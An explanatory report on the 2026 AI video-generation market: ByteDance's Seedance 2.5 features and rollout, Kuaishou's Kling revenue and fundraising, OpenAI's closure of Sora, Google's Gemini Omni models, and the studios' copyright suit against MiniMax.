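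Some references control a shot's layout and movement. A director can build a rough scene from plain grey 3D shapes, known as a clay render, and animate the characters and camera. Seedance 2.5 then follows this layout while taking the characters, materials and colours from other references. This spares the director from having to describe camera movement in a prompt, which is hard to do exactly when, for example, the camera circles two moving people. The model can also use the layout to place shadows. 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a hands-on test on a Chinese technology site, mentions plug-ins for the 3D programs Maya and Blender, which artists use to build such scenes.

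Seedance 2.5 can also take an audio recording as its only reference, according to APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models. H3 does not allow this. The option would suit someone who has a finished song or voice-over but no pictures yet.

### Editing by the second and by the object

Before generating a clip, users can specify what should happen in each time span. Afterwards, they can change the characters, action or plot within one span. 钛媒体 reports that users can set these times to within a second. This precision is useful when a product in a commercial has to appear just as the narrator names it, or when a knock at the door in a drama has to interrupt a particular line.

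One of ByteDance's examples keeps the people and actions in a 15-second breakfast scene and changes only the camera movement. The camera skims past a frying pan and follows the toast for the first four seconds, tracks a flipping egg until the seventh, films from above until the eleventh, and finishes with a handheld close-up.

Users can also change part of the frame. 凤凰网 gives the example of turning a red bottle on a table blue. Previously the user had to regenerate the whole clip, which also changed the camera movement, lighting and acting. With a local edit, an advertiser could keep an actor's best performance and swap the product or the background for each market. Local edits also make long takes more practical, because a producer can fix a flaw in second 28 without discarding the first 27 seconds.

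Seedance 2.5 can also edit green-screen footage. In ByteDance's example, a footballer appears to train outdoors, sit with friends in a locker room and then score in an international match. The model replaces the surroundings and adjusts the player's clothes, hair, gait and lighting to suit each place.

ByteDance hasn't disclosed how Seedance 2.5 keeps the rest of the frame unchanged during an edit. In the tests of Seedance 2.0, every model sometimes failed to make an edit or changed things it should have left alone. Seedance 2.0 was the best of four at preserving the rest of the video, scoring 3.75 out of 5. It scored 2.20 out of 3 for carrying out the edit, slightly behind Kling O1 at 2.29. Small unwanted changes matter in advertising, where a client may reject a video because one letter on a label has changed.

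ByteDance also worked on two common problems with AI videos. Many look artificial, with what 凤凰网 calls "oiliness" (shiny skin, odd materials and oversaturated colours), and some include subtitles or background music that the user didn't request. The music is a particular nuisance for editors, because a scene is hard to cut when music is already mixed into it.

### 720p, 1080p or 4K

Reports on the resolution of Seedance 2.5 conflict because they describe different products at different times. When ByteDance previewed the model in June, The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* reported that it would generate 4K video directly. The launch post on 31 July gave no resolution, and the first listings on outside platforms gave much lower ones.

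Runware, which offers many companies' models through one API, and AdGreetz, an advertising platform, listed only 480p and 720p for Seedance 2.5. *The Seedance family, from 1.0 to 2.5*, a blog post from rgb.ir, reports the same two options for 2.5 in the price list of Runway, an American video company that was offering the older 2.0 at up to 4K. Chen and colleagues give 2.0's native resolutions as 480p and 720p, so its 4K output was not native.

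By late August, APIYI offered 1080p output. Magnific's documentation, *Seedance 2.5 Pro integration*, also lists it. A third platform, MuAPI, advertises a 4K version but says it upscales the model's 720p output.

| Product or seller | Highest resolution for Seedance 2.5 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaoyunque | 720p | 1 August |
| Runware | 720p | Undated |
| AdGreetz | 720p | Undated |
| Runway | 720p | Undated |
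| APIYI | 1080p | 28 August |
| Magnific | 1080p | Undated |
| MuAPI | 4K, enlarged from 720p | Undated |
| Seedance 2.5 4K | 4K | 23 October |

The last row describes a separate model. According to 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026), ByteDance gave it special training on facial expressions, small movements and fine detail, and calls it the strongest model of the 2.5 generation. Users can test a shot at 480p and generate the 4K version once they are satisfied. A 4K frame has about 19 times as many pixels as a 480p frame, so this saves a lot of computation on rejected shots.

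The 4K model also supports 10-bit colour, which allows 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue instead of the usual 256. This reduces the bands that can appear in a clear sky or a dark wall. *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型* (杨, 2026) reports that small print in reference images, such as the text on packaging, is also easier to read.

### Where and when people could use it

ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 abroad gradually. The model came out in China in February on Doubao, Jimeng and Volcano Engine. CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, first offered it to some paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) records its later release in more of Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, parts of Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States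 on 7 April. At first, CapCut did not let users make videos from pictures of real faces, which ruled out many advertisements with actors.

The newer model reached several regions much faster. On 30 July, DoNews' *Seedance2.5* reported that the model would appear the next day on Jimeng and on overseas platforms such as Pika, and that the Volcano Engine API would follow about a week later. The rollout in China had begun by 13:33 on 31 July, when 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026) covered the launch.

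CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) promised access outside China from the following week to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. Dreamina (2026), ByteDance's international site for AI images and video, announced the same terms. Neither included the United States, although both offered ByteDance's new image model there on the same day. The omission therefore seems specific to video, but CapCut gave no reason for it. Americans may still be able to use Seedance 2.5 through other companies, since Runway listed it.

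The API's opening date is less clear. APIYI announced on 28 August that it was selling access to a version labelled "doubao-seedance-2-5-260628". The last six digits look like a date, 28 June 2026. The equivalent label for Seedance 2.0 ends in 260128, and that model came out less than two weeks after 28 January. If the digits mean the same thing in both labels, ByteDance had a version of 2.5 ready in time for its original July target and held it back for about a month.

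ByteDance was more selective with the 4K model. On 22 October, 钛媒体's *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用* reported a trial with 20 studios and directors around the world, each of whom could use the model only for a particular work. One of these works was a major series due on Chinese satellite television as early as November. Volcano Engine formally released the model a day later, but 第一财经's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) noted that only some business customers had access. Volcano Engine opened the 4K API to all its customers on 16 November.

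ByteDance is also building a tool around the model. According to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*, in August the company was privately testing Seedance Studio, which takes a project from the first plan through generation and revision to a finished film.

### Known weaknesses

ByteDance admitted at launch that Seedance 2.5 has weaknesses in complex motion and in scenes with several interacting subjects. Seedance 2.0 had both weaknesses too. When animating still images of groups in motion, it scored only 3.00 out of 5 for movement and 2.88 for following the prompt. It scored 2.87 for movement in scenes of everyday physical cause and effect.

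Chen and colleagues also listed lip-sync errors when several people speak, distorted audio, inaccurate text, and trouble keeping several characters consistent. ByteDance has not published comparable scores for 2.5, so it is hard to tell how many of these faults it has fixed. 钛媒体's tester found that 2.5 produces longer, steadier clips but still falls short on details. Ordinary scenes are often the hardest. In a micro-drama, two characters may talk over each other in an argument before one grabs the other's arm, so the model has to handle two voices, two faces and physical contact at once.

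## Kuaishou's Kling and the money in AI video

Kuaishou, the third company in Bloomberg's claim, has the clearest record of earning money from AI video. It has repeatedly published revenue figures for its Kling model, and it disclosed much more in 2026 when it sold part of the Kling business to outside investors. Kling's sales grew very quickly until March 2026, then seem to have levelled off for at least three months. The business was still losing a lot of money in 2025, the last year for which Kuaishou gave a figure.

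### From Kling 1.0 to Kling 4.0

Kuaishou made more than 30 major updates to Kling in the two years after its June 2024 launch. It sells subscriptions to professional and semi-professional creators, and API access to businesses. This is from Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), the stock-exchange filing in which it announced the sale.

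In the second quarter of 2026, Kuaishou added 4K output to Kling 3.0, which it had released in February. It also launched a faster, cheaper version called Turbo and tools that let AI agents order clips in bulk. Two advertisements made with Kling won a Silver Lion and two Bronze Lions at that year's Cannes Lions advertising festival, as Kuaishou (2026) noted in its second-quarter results.

Kling 4.0 entered testing on 28 September, two months after ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5. It makes single clips up to 30 seconds long, the same limit as Seedance 2.5, at up to 4K resolution, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. Users can specify how a shot should look at several points and change part of a clip without regenerating all of it. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) describes a cheaper version, Kling 4.0 Flash, as meant for micro-dramas and marketing material. Kuaishou opened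 Kling 4.0 to all users on 15 October. It released the API to businesses and developers worldwide on 28 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026).

### What Kling earns

Kling's revenue passed 300 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*. Lv (2025) reported in *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* that Kuaishou expected in November to make $140 million from Kling for the whole year, more than double its original target of $60 million. Kling's revenue for the year was about 1.1 billion yuan, or $160 million at the rate of 6.82 yuan to the dollar used in Kuaishou's filing.

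Kling's revenue then passed 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Wen Yuanxu, Kling's head of product and operations, gave this figure in *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 经济参考报. Second-quarter revenue was more than 850 million yuan, which brought the half-year total to 1.5 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). Kling still brought in only about 2.4% of Kuaishou's revenue that quarter, as the group makes most of its money from advertising and live streaming.

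Brokers had forecast that Kling's third-quarter revenue would stay at about 850 million yuan, according to *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, an opinion column from DoNews. On the November results call, Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said that Kling's receipts had risen since the full launch of Kling 4.0 (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). That rise came in the fourth quarter, and receipts differ from revenue. If a customer pays for a year's subscription in October, the whole payment counts towards October's receipts, but the company normally records it as revenue a month at a time.

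Wen said Kling passed 100 million users in early June, up from 60 million at the end of 2025. Second-quarter revenue was about 8.5 yuan ($1.25) per user, and some of that came from businesses using the API, so most users must pay little or nothing.

According to the Fortune article *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026), Kling says that 70% of its revenue comes from outside China. If so, Kling does not depend mainly on its home market, which has little American competition, and its sales are better evidence for Bloomberg's claim than purely domestic sales would be. The figure does not show how much of the revenue comes from the United States.

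### What "annualised" revenue means

In its filing, Kuaishou put Kling's annualised revenue in March 2026 at about $500 million. A company gets this kind of figure by taking one month's revenue and multiplying it by 12. Reversing the calculation gives the revenue for March:

$500 million ÷ 12 = $41.7 million

$41.7 million × 6.82 = 284 million yuan

Converting the other figures to a monthly average in the same way makes them easier to compare:

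| Period | Published figure | Yuan per month |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | More than 300 million yuan | 100 million |
| December 2025 | More than $20 million | 136 million |
| January to March 2026 | More than 650 million yuan | 217 million |
| March 2026 alone | About $500 million annualised | 284 million |
| April to June 2026 | More than 850 million yuan | 283 million |

Kling's monthly revenue roughly doubled between December and March, but the average month in the second quarter was no higher than March. Revenue rose by 30% from the first quarter to the second mainly because January and February had been much weaker, at about 183 million yuan each. The published figures are rounded, so revenue may have grown by a few per cent after March. If the brokers were right about the third quarter, though, Kling's revenue stayed about the same for half a year.

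Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, not a forecast. It can be too high, because subscribers can cancel, a studio can send its API requests to a cheaper model the next day, and a burst of sales from a new version can soon fade. For a growing business, it can be too low. Kling's annualised revenue was $100 million in March 2025, but Kling earned about $160 million that year.

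### Costs and losses

Kling lost 0.5 billion yuan in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025. Its 2025 revenue was 1.1 billion yuan, so it must have spent about 3 billion that year, or 2.7 yuan for every yuan it earned.

These figures are unaudited. Kuaishou calculated them as if it had already moved the whole business into Beijing Kling, the subsidiary in which the investors bought shares. On that basis, Beijing Kling had total assets of 244 million yuan at the end of 2025, while the Kuaishou group invested about 11 billion yuan that year in equipment and other long-term assets. Kling therefore probably relied on computers owned by its parent or outside suppliers. If so, its loss depends partly on how much Kuaishou charged it for computing.

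Kuaishou planned to raise this investment to 26 billion yuan in 2026, mainly to provide computing for Kling and its other large models. That is far more than Kling earns in a year, but the equipment should last several years and is not only for Kling. According to 每日经济新闻, Kuaishou spent most of the money in the first half of 2026 and expects Kling to rent more of its computing in future. DoNews puts ByteDance's planned investment at about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times as much, although ByteDance has many more uses for it.

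The spending has hurt Kuaishou's results. The group reported a loss of 960 million yuan for the third quarter of 2026, and its shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Research and development costs rose 42% from a year earlier. But Kling was only part of the problem, because advertising revenue also fell by 11% and live-streaming revenue by 19%.

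Kling has also lost technical leaders. DoNews reports that Zhang Di, who laid its technical foundations, left in 2025, and that Li Han, who led its underlying models, left in November 2026 after less than five months.

### Selling a share of Kling

In May 2026, Kuaishou reportedly hoped to raise $2 billion for Kling at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI in $2 billion funding round* (2026). The terms it announced on 2 July valued Kling at $15 billion before the investment and let investors put in up to $3 billion. If they invested the full amount, Kling would be worth $18 billion and they would own 16.7% of it. Kuaishou called the round the largest ever for a developer of AI video models, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Secures Nearly $3 Billion for AI Video Unit* (2026).

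The round closed on 30 October at 19.8 billion yuan, or $2.9 billion. *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* (徐, 2026) reports that it fell short of the limit because two entities belonging to BlueFive, a Middle Eastern investor, did not pay everything they had promised. Other investors took over part of BlueFive's commitment. They included the software company Kingdee and the chip designer MetaX, according to *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026). Kuaishou kept about 68% of Kling and still includes its results in the group's accounts.

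Alibaba's cloud unit and Tencent each agreed to invest about 1.36 billion yuan ($200 million), and Baidu agreed to invest a quarter as much. Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion* also lists the investment firm CPE, Citic Securities and the television producer Huace as investors. Several state-backed funds took part. At the end of August, Kuaishou (2026) announced that China's national AI fund would invest 1.4 billion yuan, more than either Alibaba or Tencent.

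The valuation reflects what investors expect Kling to become. Even the $15 billion figure is 30 times Kling's annualised revenue in March and more than 90 times its 2025 revenue. Kuaishou justified the price by pointing to Kling's growth, the valuations of listed AI companies and the investors' willingness to pay. For the price to make sense, Kling would have to sell far more and eventually make a profit.

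If Kling has not gone public by 30 October 2031, the investors can generally require it to buy back their shares for the original price plus 8% simple interest a year. With five years of interest, Kling would owe them about 27.7 billion yuan on the 19.8 billion they invested. Ordinary shares do not carry this buyback right, so the headline valuation probably overstates what the whole company is worth. The right also gives Kling a strong reason to go public, and DoNews reports that the company plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

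### Money for Kling's competitors

Investors also put large sums into smaller Chinese video companies that summer. Shengshu, which makes the Vidu models, raised $500 million in July in a round led by Alibaba's cloud unit. PixVerse completed a 2.98 billion yuan round the same month, with Alibaba leading the last part. In June, Yanyu Technology, which runs the video-making platform LibTV, raised nearly $300 million at a valuation of more than $2 billion. Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) reported that these three companies and Kling raised nearly 30 billion yuan in three months, of which Kling accounted for about two-thirds.

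Alibaba invested in Kling, Shengshu and PixVerse while developing its own video models. It could therefore benefit from growth in AI video whichever of them does best, so its investments are weak evidence of which company it expects to win.

The available sales figures for smaller companies are much lower than Kling's and measure different things. 王 (2026), in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？*, reports that PixVerse had more than $40 million in annualised subscription revenue in October 2025. HiDream signed contracts worth more than 400 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which become revenue only as the company does the work. 经济参考报 also lists problems that large funding rounds do not solve, including high computing costs, copyright risks and consumers who soon stop using the products.

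### Why market share is hard to calculate

ByteDance may earn far more from AI video than Kuaishou. 王 cites a report by the Chinese business publication LatePost that Seedance-related businesses had reached about $2 billion in annualised revenue, four times Kling's figure for March. The $2 billion figure is not a company disclosure, it is unclear which products it covers, and ByteDance's cloud chief has denied rumours of very high Seedance revenue. Kuaishou says that Kling leads the world in commercialising AI video, but Kling does not lead in revenue if LatePost's figure is even roughly right.

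This uncertainty alone makes any estimate of market share unreliable. If Seedance brings in $2 billion a year and Kling $500 million, Kling has 20% of their combined sales. If Seedance actually brings in $1 billion, Kling's share rises to 33%. Both percentages leave out all other companies.

MiniMax's total revenue would overstate its video business because it includes language and music models. But its video revenue could understate how widely people use H3, because companies that run the model on their own computers may pay MiniMax nothing. Adding Runway's sales to ByteDance's would count some of the same money twice, because Runway resells Seedance alongside its own models. Google includes video generation in subscriptions that also cover its chatbot and online storage, so calculating its video revenue would require deciding how much of each payment is for video.

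Kling's revenue shows that a Chinese company can build a large AI video business with mostly foreign customers. Showing that Chinese companies earn more from AI video than American ones would require figures for Google and Runway calculated in the same way.

Including AI-made dramas would make the market much larger. Kunlun Tech, a Chinese company with drama apps abroad, told 经济参考报 that its AI drama platforms had passed $700 million in annualised revenue by the end of June. That is more than Kling's figure for March, but it comes largely from selling entertainment. Adding the revenue of both businesses would again count some money twice, because drama producers pay for video models out of their shows' revenue.

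Citic Securities compared AI video with the history of game engines, the software on which developers build video games, and predicted that three or four large companies would end up sharing the market. Citic is one of the lead investors in Kling, so its forecast needs some caution.

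## OpenAI's exit from video and Google's Gemini Omni

When the two Chinese models came out on 31 July 2026, OpenAI had closed its Sora video app and was eight weeks away from closing the API. Google, meanwhile, had launched a new family of video models, Gemini Omni, in May, and it released updates in August and November. Sora had been the best-known American video product, but several smaller American companies were also selling video generation.

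### Sora from preview to shutdown

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) describes that first model as the point at which video generation began to work. Larger training runs had produced simple abilities such as object permanence, meaning that an object briefly hidden from view is still there afterward.

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with dialogue and sound effects matched to the picture. OpenAI released it with a social app in which people could put themselves into short videos and share them. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

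Developers could also use Sora 2 through an API. It made clips of up to 20 seconds at up to 1080p, compared with H3's limit of 15 seconds, and could extend a clip in stages to two minutes. But according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, the API rejected input images containing human faces, blocked the generation of real people and allowed only material suitable for viewers under 18. A micro-drama producer who wanted the same actor in 40 episodes could not upload the actor's photograph. This supports the complaint from Ben Chiang of Director AI about American content controls, although CapCut at first imposed a similar ban on real faces with Seedance 2.0.

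OpenAI announced the shutdown of Sora on 24 March 2026. VentureBeat noted that the company had kept updating Sora until that week, and OpenAI had published a post on using it safely the day before. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said customers could spend leftover credits on Codex, the company's coding tool.

The API closed on 24 September as planned, which OpenAI confirms in its developer guide. Sora's developers got exactly six months' notice, the minimum OpenAI promises before it retires a generally available model. OpenAI stopped selling video but continued to develop still images. Its list of retired models, *Deprecations*, recommends a newer image model to users of the old ones but has no replacement for Sora.

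The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had planned to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Disney had also agreed to become a major customer for OpenAI's other products, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the two companies were still looking for a way to work together.

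### What Sora cost

OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it needed to focus its staff and computing power. A spokesperson told Axios that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, with robotics as the goal. Altman said that OpenAI had to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on other things, including automated researchers, and described the closure as one of many hard decisions about resources.

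The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct reason: Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Kotaku quotes the sentence, which cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Journal also reported that the app's daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000.

If both figures are right, OpenAI was losing about $2 a day on Sora for each remaining daily user. To break even, it would have needed roughly $60 more per month from each one, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Many of these users paid nothing. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that invited users could make about five ten-second videos a day for free.

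*Why Sora failed*, by the investment research company Sacra, puts the cost far higher, at $15 million a day. It estimates that each ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time and cost $1.30. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 per user even at the app's peak. That is hard to believe, because the free limit was about five. At the same price, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half for each of the later 500,000 users. The Journal's figure is a loss rather than a total cost, so the two are not directly comparable, but it fits the number of users much better.

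### Did OpenAI choose to leave?

One explanation for China's position in video is that American labs chose to spend their computing power on language and coding models. OpenAI's exit is good evidence for this. On the day Altman told staff that Sora would close, he also told them that OpenAI had finished initial development of a new language model, codenamed Spud, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* in The Information. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* says that closing Sora would free computing capacity for Spud. DeepLearning.AI's account adds that OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's capacity to Spud before announcing the shutdown.

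OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, which was competing for programmers and business customers. While a chip is generating one free video for 40 minutes, it can't be used to write code for a paying company. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes unprofitable products that used a lot of computing power as the obvious ones to cut.

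OpenAI could have afforded Sora's losses, but it was short of chips. A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 0.3% of the more than $120 billion OpenAI was raising at the time. Kuaishou lost about $280 million on Kling in 2025 and found investors to fund more spending.

Sora also appears to have been failing as a product. Users were leaving months before OpenAI closed it. Soon after the announcement, Sora 2 Pro, the more expensive version, ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kuaishou, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora had been falling behind its competitors, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder also mentions copyright problems and a fear inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand.

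There is only weak evidence that OpenAI was unable to build a good enough video model, rather than unable to earn enough from one. Sora 2 was six months old, in a field where companies release new models every few months. The Sora team had proposed training a successor that would work inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that it would cost too much and cancelled all its video training, so nobody outside the company can tell how good that model would have been.

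Sora's commercial failure is clearer, but only one kind of product failed. OpenAI had built a social network for the general public and let many people use it for free. Kuaishou sold Kling to creators and businesses, and earned about $42 million from it in March 2026, the month OpenAI gave up on Sora. Customers were willing to pay for AI video, although Kling's sales had not covered its costs the year before. Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes Sora's closure to a combination of operating costs, competition and changed priorities. That seems right, because each made the others worse. It was easier for OpenAI to move chips to other work when Sora's use was falling and its rivals were strong.

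OpenAI's exit is weak evidence that American labs in general are retreating from video. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes American developers as retreating from the consumer market, but OpenAI is its only example. Google also has to divide its chips between video, language and coding, yet it kept building video models. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described xAI and Google as having "forged ahead" while OpenAI cut back. A shortage of computing power does not force a company out of video in China either. MiniMax trained H3 even though it is far smaller than OpenAI and also makes language models.

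Having an existing audience may matter more in AI video than nationality. ByteDance could put Seedance 2.0 into CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users, and Google can put its models into YouTube, while OpenAI tried to build a video audience from nothing. Sacra similarly expects OpenAI's withdrawal to leave video model development to profitable companies such as Google and ByteDance. MiniMax doesn't fit this pattern, since it has no comparable platform.

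OpenAI's motives made no difference to a studio looking for a video model in July, but they matter for how long a Chinese lead might last, since a company that chose to leave could come back. OpenAI has already considered a partial return. In October it was negotiating with a start-up that wanted to turn Sora into a professional film tool, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), relaying The Information. The start-up's founders were the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora at OpenAI.

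OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up, but the two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights. The start-up also planned to train its own video models if it could raise enough money. OpenAI would probably need to do more than revive Sora 2 to return to video. The model would be a year old and competing with Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0, and OpenAI has lost the person who led the project.

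### Gemini Omni Flash

Google introduced Gemini Omni at its developer conference in May 2026. The first model in the family, Gemini Omni Flash, accepts text, images, audio and video, and produces video with sound. Google began releasing it to paying subscribers the same day, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). Google also distributed it through YouTube and Flow, its filmmaking tool.

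Google kept its existing video model, Veo 3.1, alongside Omni. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists Veo under "specialized models", as a tool for generating cinematic video with audio, and lists Omni with the main Gemini models. Omni combines Gemini's language abilities with video generation and can reply in text as well as video. H3, by comparison, relies on a separate Alibaba model to interpret its prompts.

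The practical difference is greatest in editing. Google's developer guide *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes how users can change a video through conversation. A developer might generate a video of a marble rolling down a track, ask for a glass marble instead, and then ask for evening light. Each request builds on the previous result, and the model should leave everything else unchanged. Omni can also edit footage it did not generate, whereas Veo 3.1 could extend only its own videos.

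Google also expects Omni to make fewer factual mistakes in what it shows. According to Agentpedia, a site for developers, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told The Verge that Omni Flash has "a lot" more knowledge of the world than Veo because it inherits Gemini's training data. If a user asks for a street in 1920s Cairo, the model has to work out the clothes, vehicles and shop signs that the prompt leaves out. In H3, Context-IR fills in such details.

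Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) gives little technical detail. Omni Flash is a transformer that Google trained on its own TPU chips, using video, audio, images and text. The video and audio had captions at different levels of detail, and Google filtered the videos for quality and safety and removed near-duplicates. The card omits the number of parameters, the compression factors and the method of generating frames. It also had no test scores when Google published it in May, because the company planned to release them with the API. Outsiders therefore know roughly as little about Omni's design as about Seedance 2.5's, and far less than about H3's.

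Google DeepMind acknowledges that Omni Flash has trouble keeping a video consistent through repeated edits, generating complex motion and rendering text accurately. ByteDance's models have similar trouble with motion and text, so these seem to be general weaknesses of current video models. Omni Flash can also change what a person in a video appears to say, which would be useful for dubbing but could also be used to fake a politician's speech. Google restricted this feature while it studied how to release it safely. It also marks Omni's videos with SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies them as AI-generated.

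Developers got a more limited product at first. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* allows up to ten images per prompt and lists audio as unsupported, although the model card includes it as an input. The preview would have been much less useful than Seedance 2.5 to a director who wanted to supply an actor's voice or a finished song.

Google has released two successors since the Chinese launches. It announced Omni 1.1 Flash, which gives developers more creative controls, on 27 August (Nangia and Fortin, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*). The current version, Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November. It makes and edits clips of up to 15 seconds, keeps them more consistent and costs 30% less, according to Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026) gives the price as $0.07 per second at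 720p, so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. The 30% reduction implies that the earlier price was about $0.10 per second.

Oberoi (2026) points out in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that the new limit is 50% longer than the old one, which means the previous version stopped at ten seconds. Google reached in November the clip length that Seedance 2.0 had offered in February, and Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 can now make clips twice as long. In the Gemini app, Omni 1.2 Flash is initially available only to Google's Ultra subscribers, but some of its features are free to try in Flow and in Google Vids, a video editor. Google also mentioned a Pro version of Omni in May but gave no specifications.

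At least one large American lab, Google, stayed in the market and kept improving its models. It was behind ByteDance on clip length and the number of references, but neither measures how good the clips look. Someone making an eight-second shot may also care more about easy editing than about a 30-second limit.

### Runway, xAI, Meta and others

Developers who had to leave Sora had several American options. The AI Map, a guide last checked on 4 June 2026, lists working video APIs from Runway and Luma, as well as Pika models available through another company's service. It also lists Veo 3.1 and China's Kling. Runway and Luma had both released strong competitors to Sora before OpenAI shipped Sora 2.

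Runway and Pika now also sell access to ByteDance's Seedance models. This makes business sense because customers who want Seedance can get it without leaving Runway. It also suggests that Runway did not expect its own models to meet every customer's needs.

xAI offers video generation through Grok Imagine, part of its Grok chatbot. Sacra describes it as having minimal guardrails and expects it to win users who want sexual content, a market that OpenAI has avoided. Grok Imagine is therefore an exception to the idea that American models are all held back by strict content rules.

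Meta took an approach closer to OpenAI's with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Vibes was still running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure. A feed gives people something to watch, but studios need a model they can direct and build into their own software. Meta's huge advertising business lets it wait longer than OpenAI could for such a feed to make money.

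## Hollywood's copyright cases and the countries excluded from H3's licence

Disney had planned to license characters to OpenAI for Sora, but it had no such agreement with MiniMax. On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over Hailuo, its image and video app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). MiniMax gives the lawsuit, filed more than ten months before H3 came out, as a reason for barring people in the United States from using the downloadable version of H3 without special permission.

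### The studios' case against MiniMax

The defendants are Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, which does business as MiniMax, and a Singapore company called Nanonoble. According to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the studios allege that MiniMax copied their films without permission to train its model, and that this copying was illegal whatever the model later produced. They also allege that Hailuo users could type a prompt and download pictures and videos of Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions, all carrying MiniMax's branding.

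The studios say these clips often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt had not mentioned, according to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. This also helps the training claim, because a model can supply the right costume unprompted only if it has learned it from somewhere. But it might have learned it from trailers, posters or fan art as well as from the films.

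The studios also accuse MiniMax of contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging other people to infringe. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used the studios' characters in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the app using those characters. It also sponsored tutorials on making videos such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. The studios say MiniMax carried on after they sent it a letter documenting the infringement and telling it to stop.

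The studios want up to $150,000 for each infringed work and a permanent injunction, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). The damages depend on the number of works, so 100 works would come to at most $15 million, however many videos people had made. An injunction could cost MiniMax more if it had to withdraw or retrain a model.

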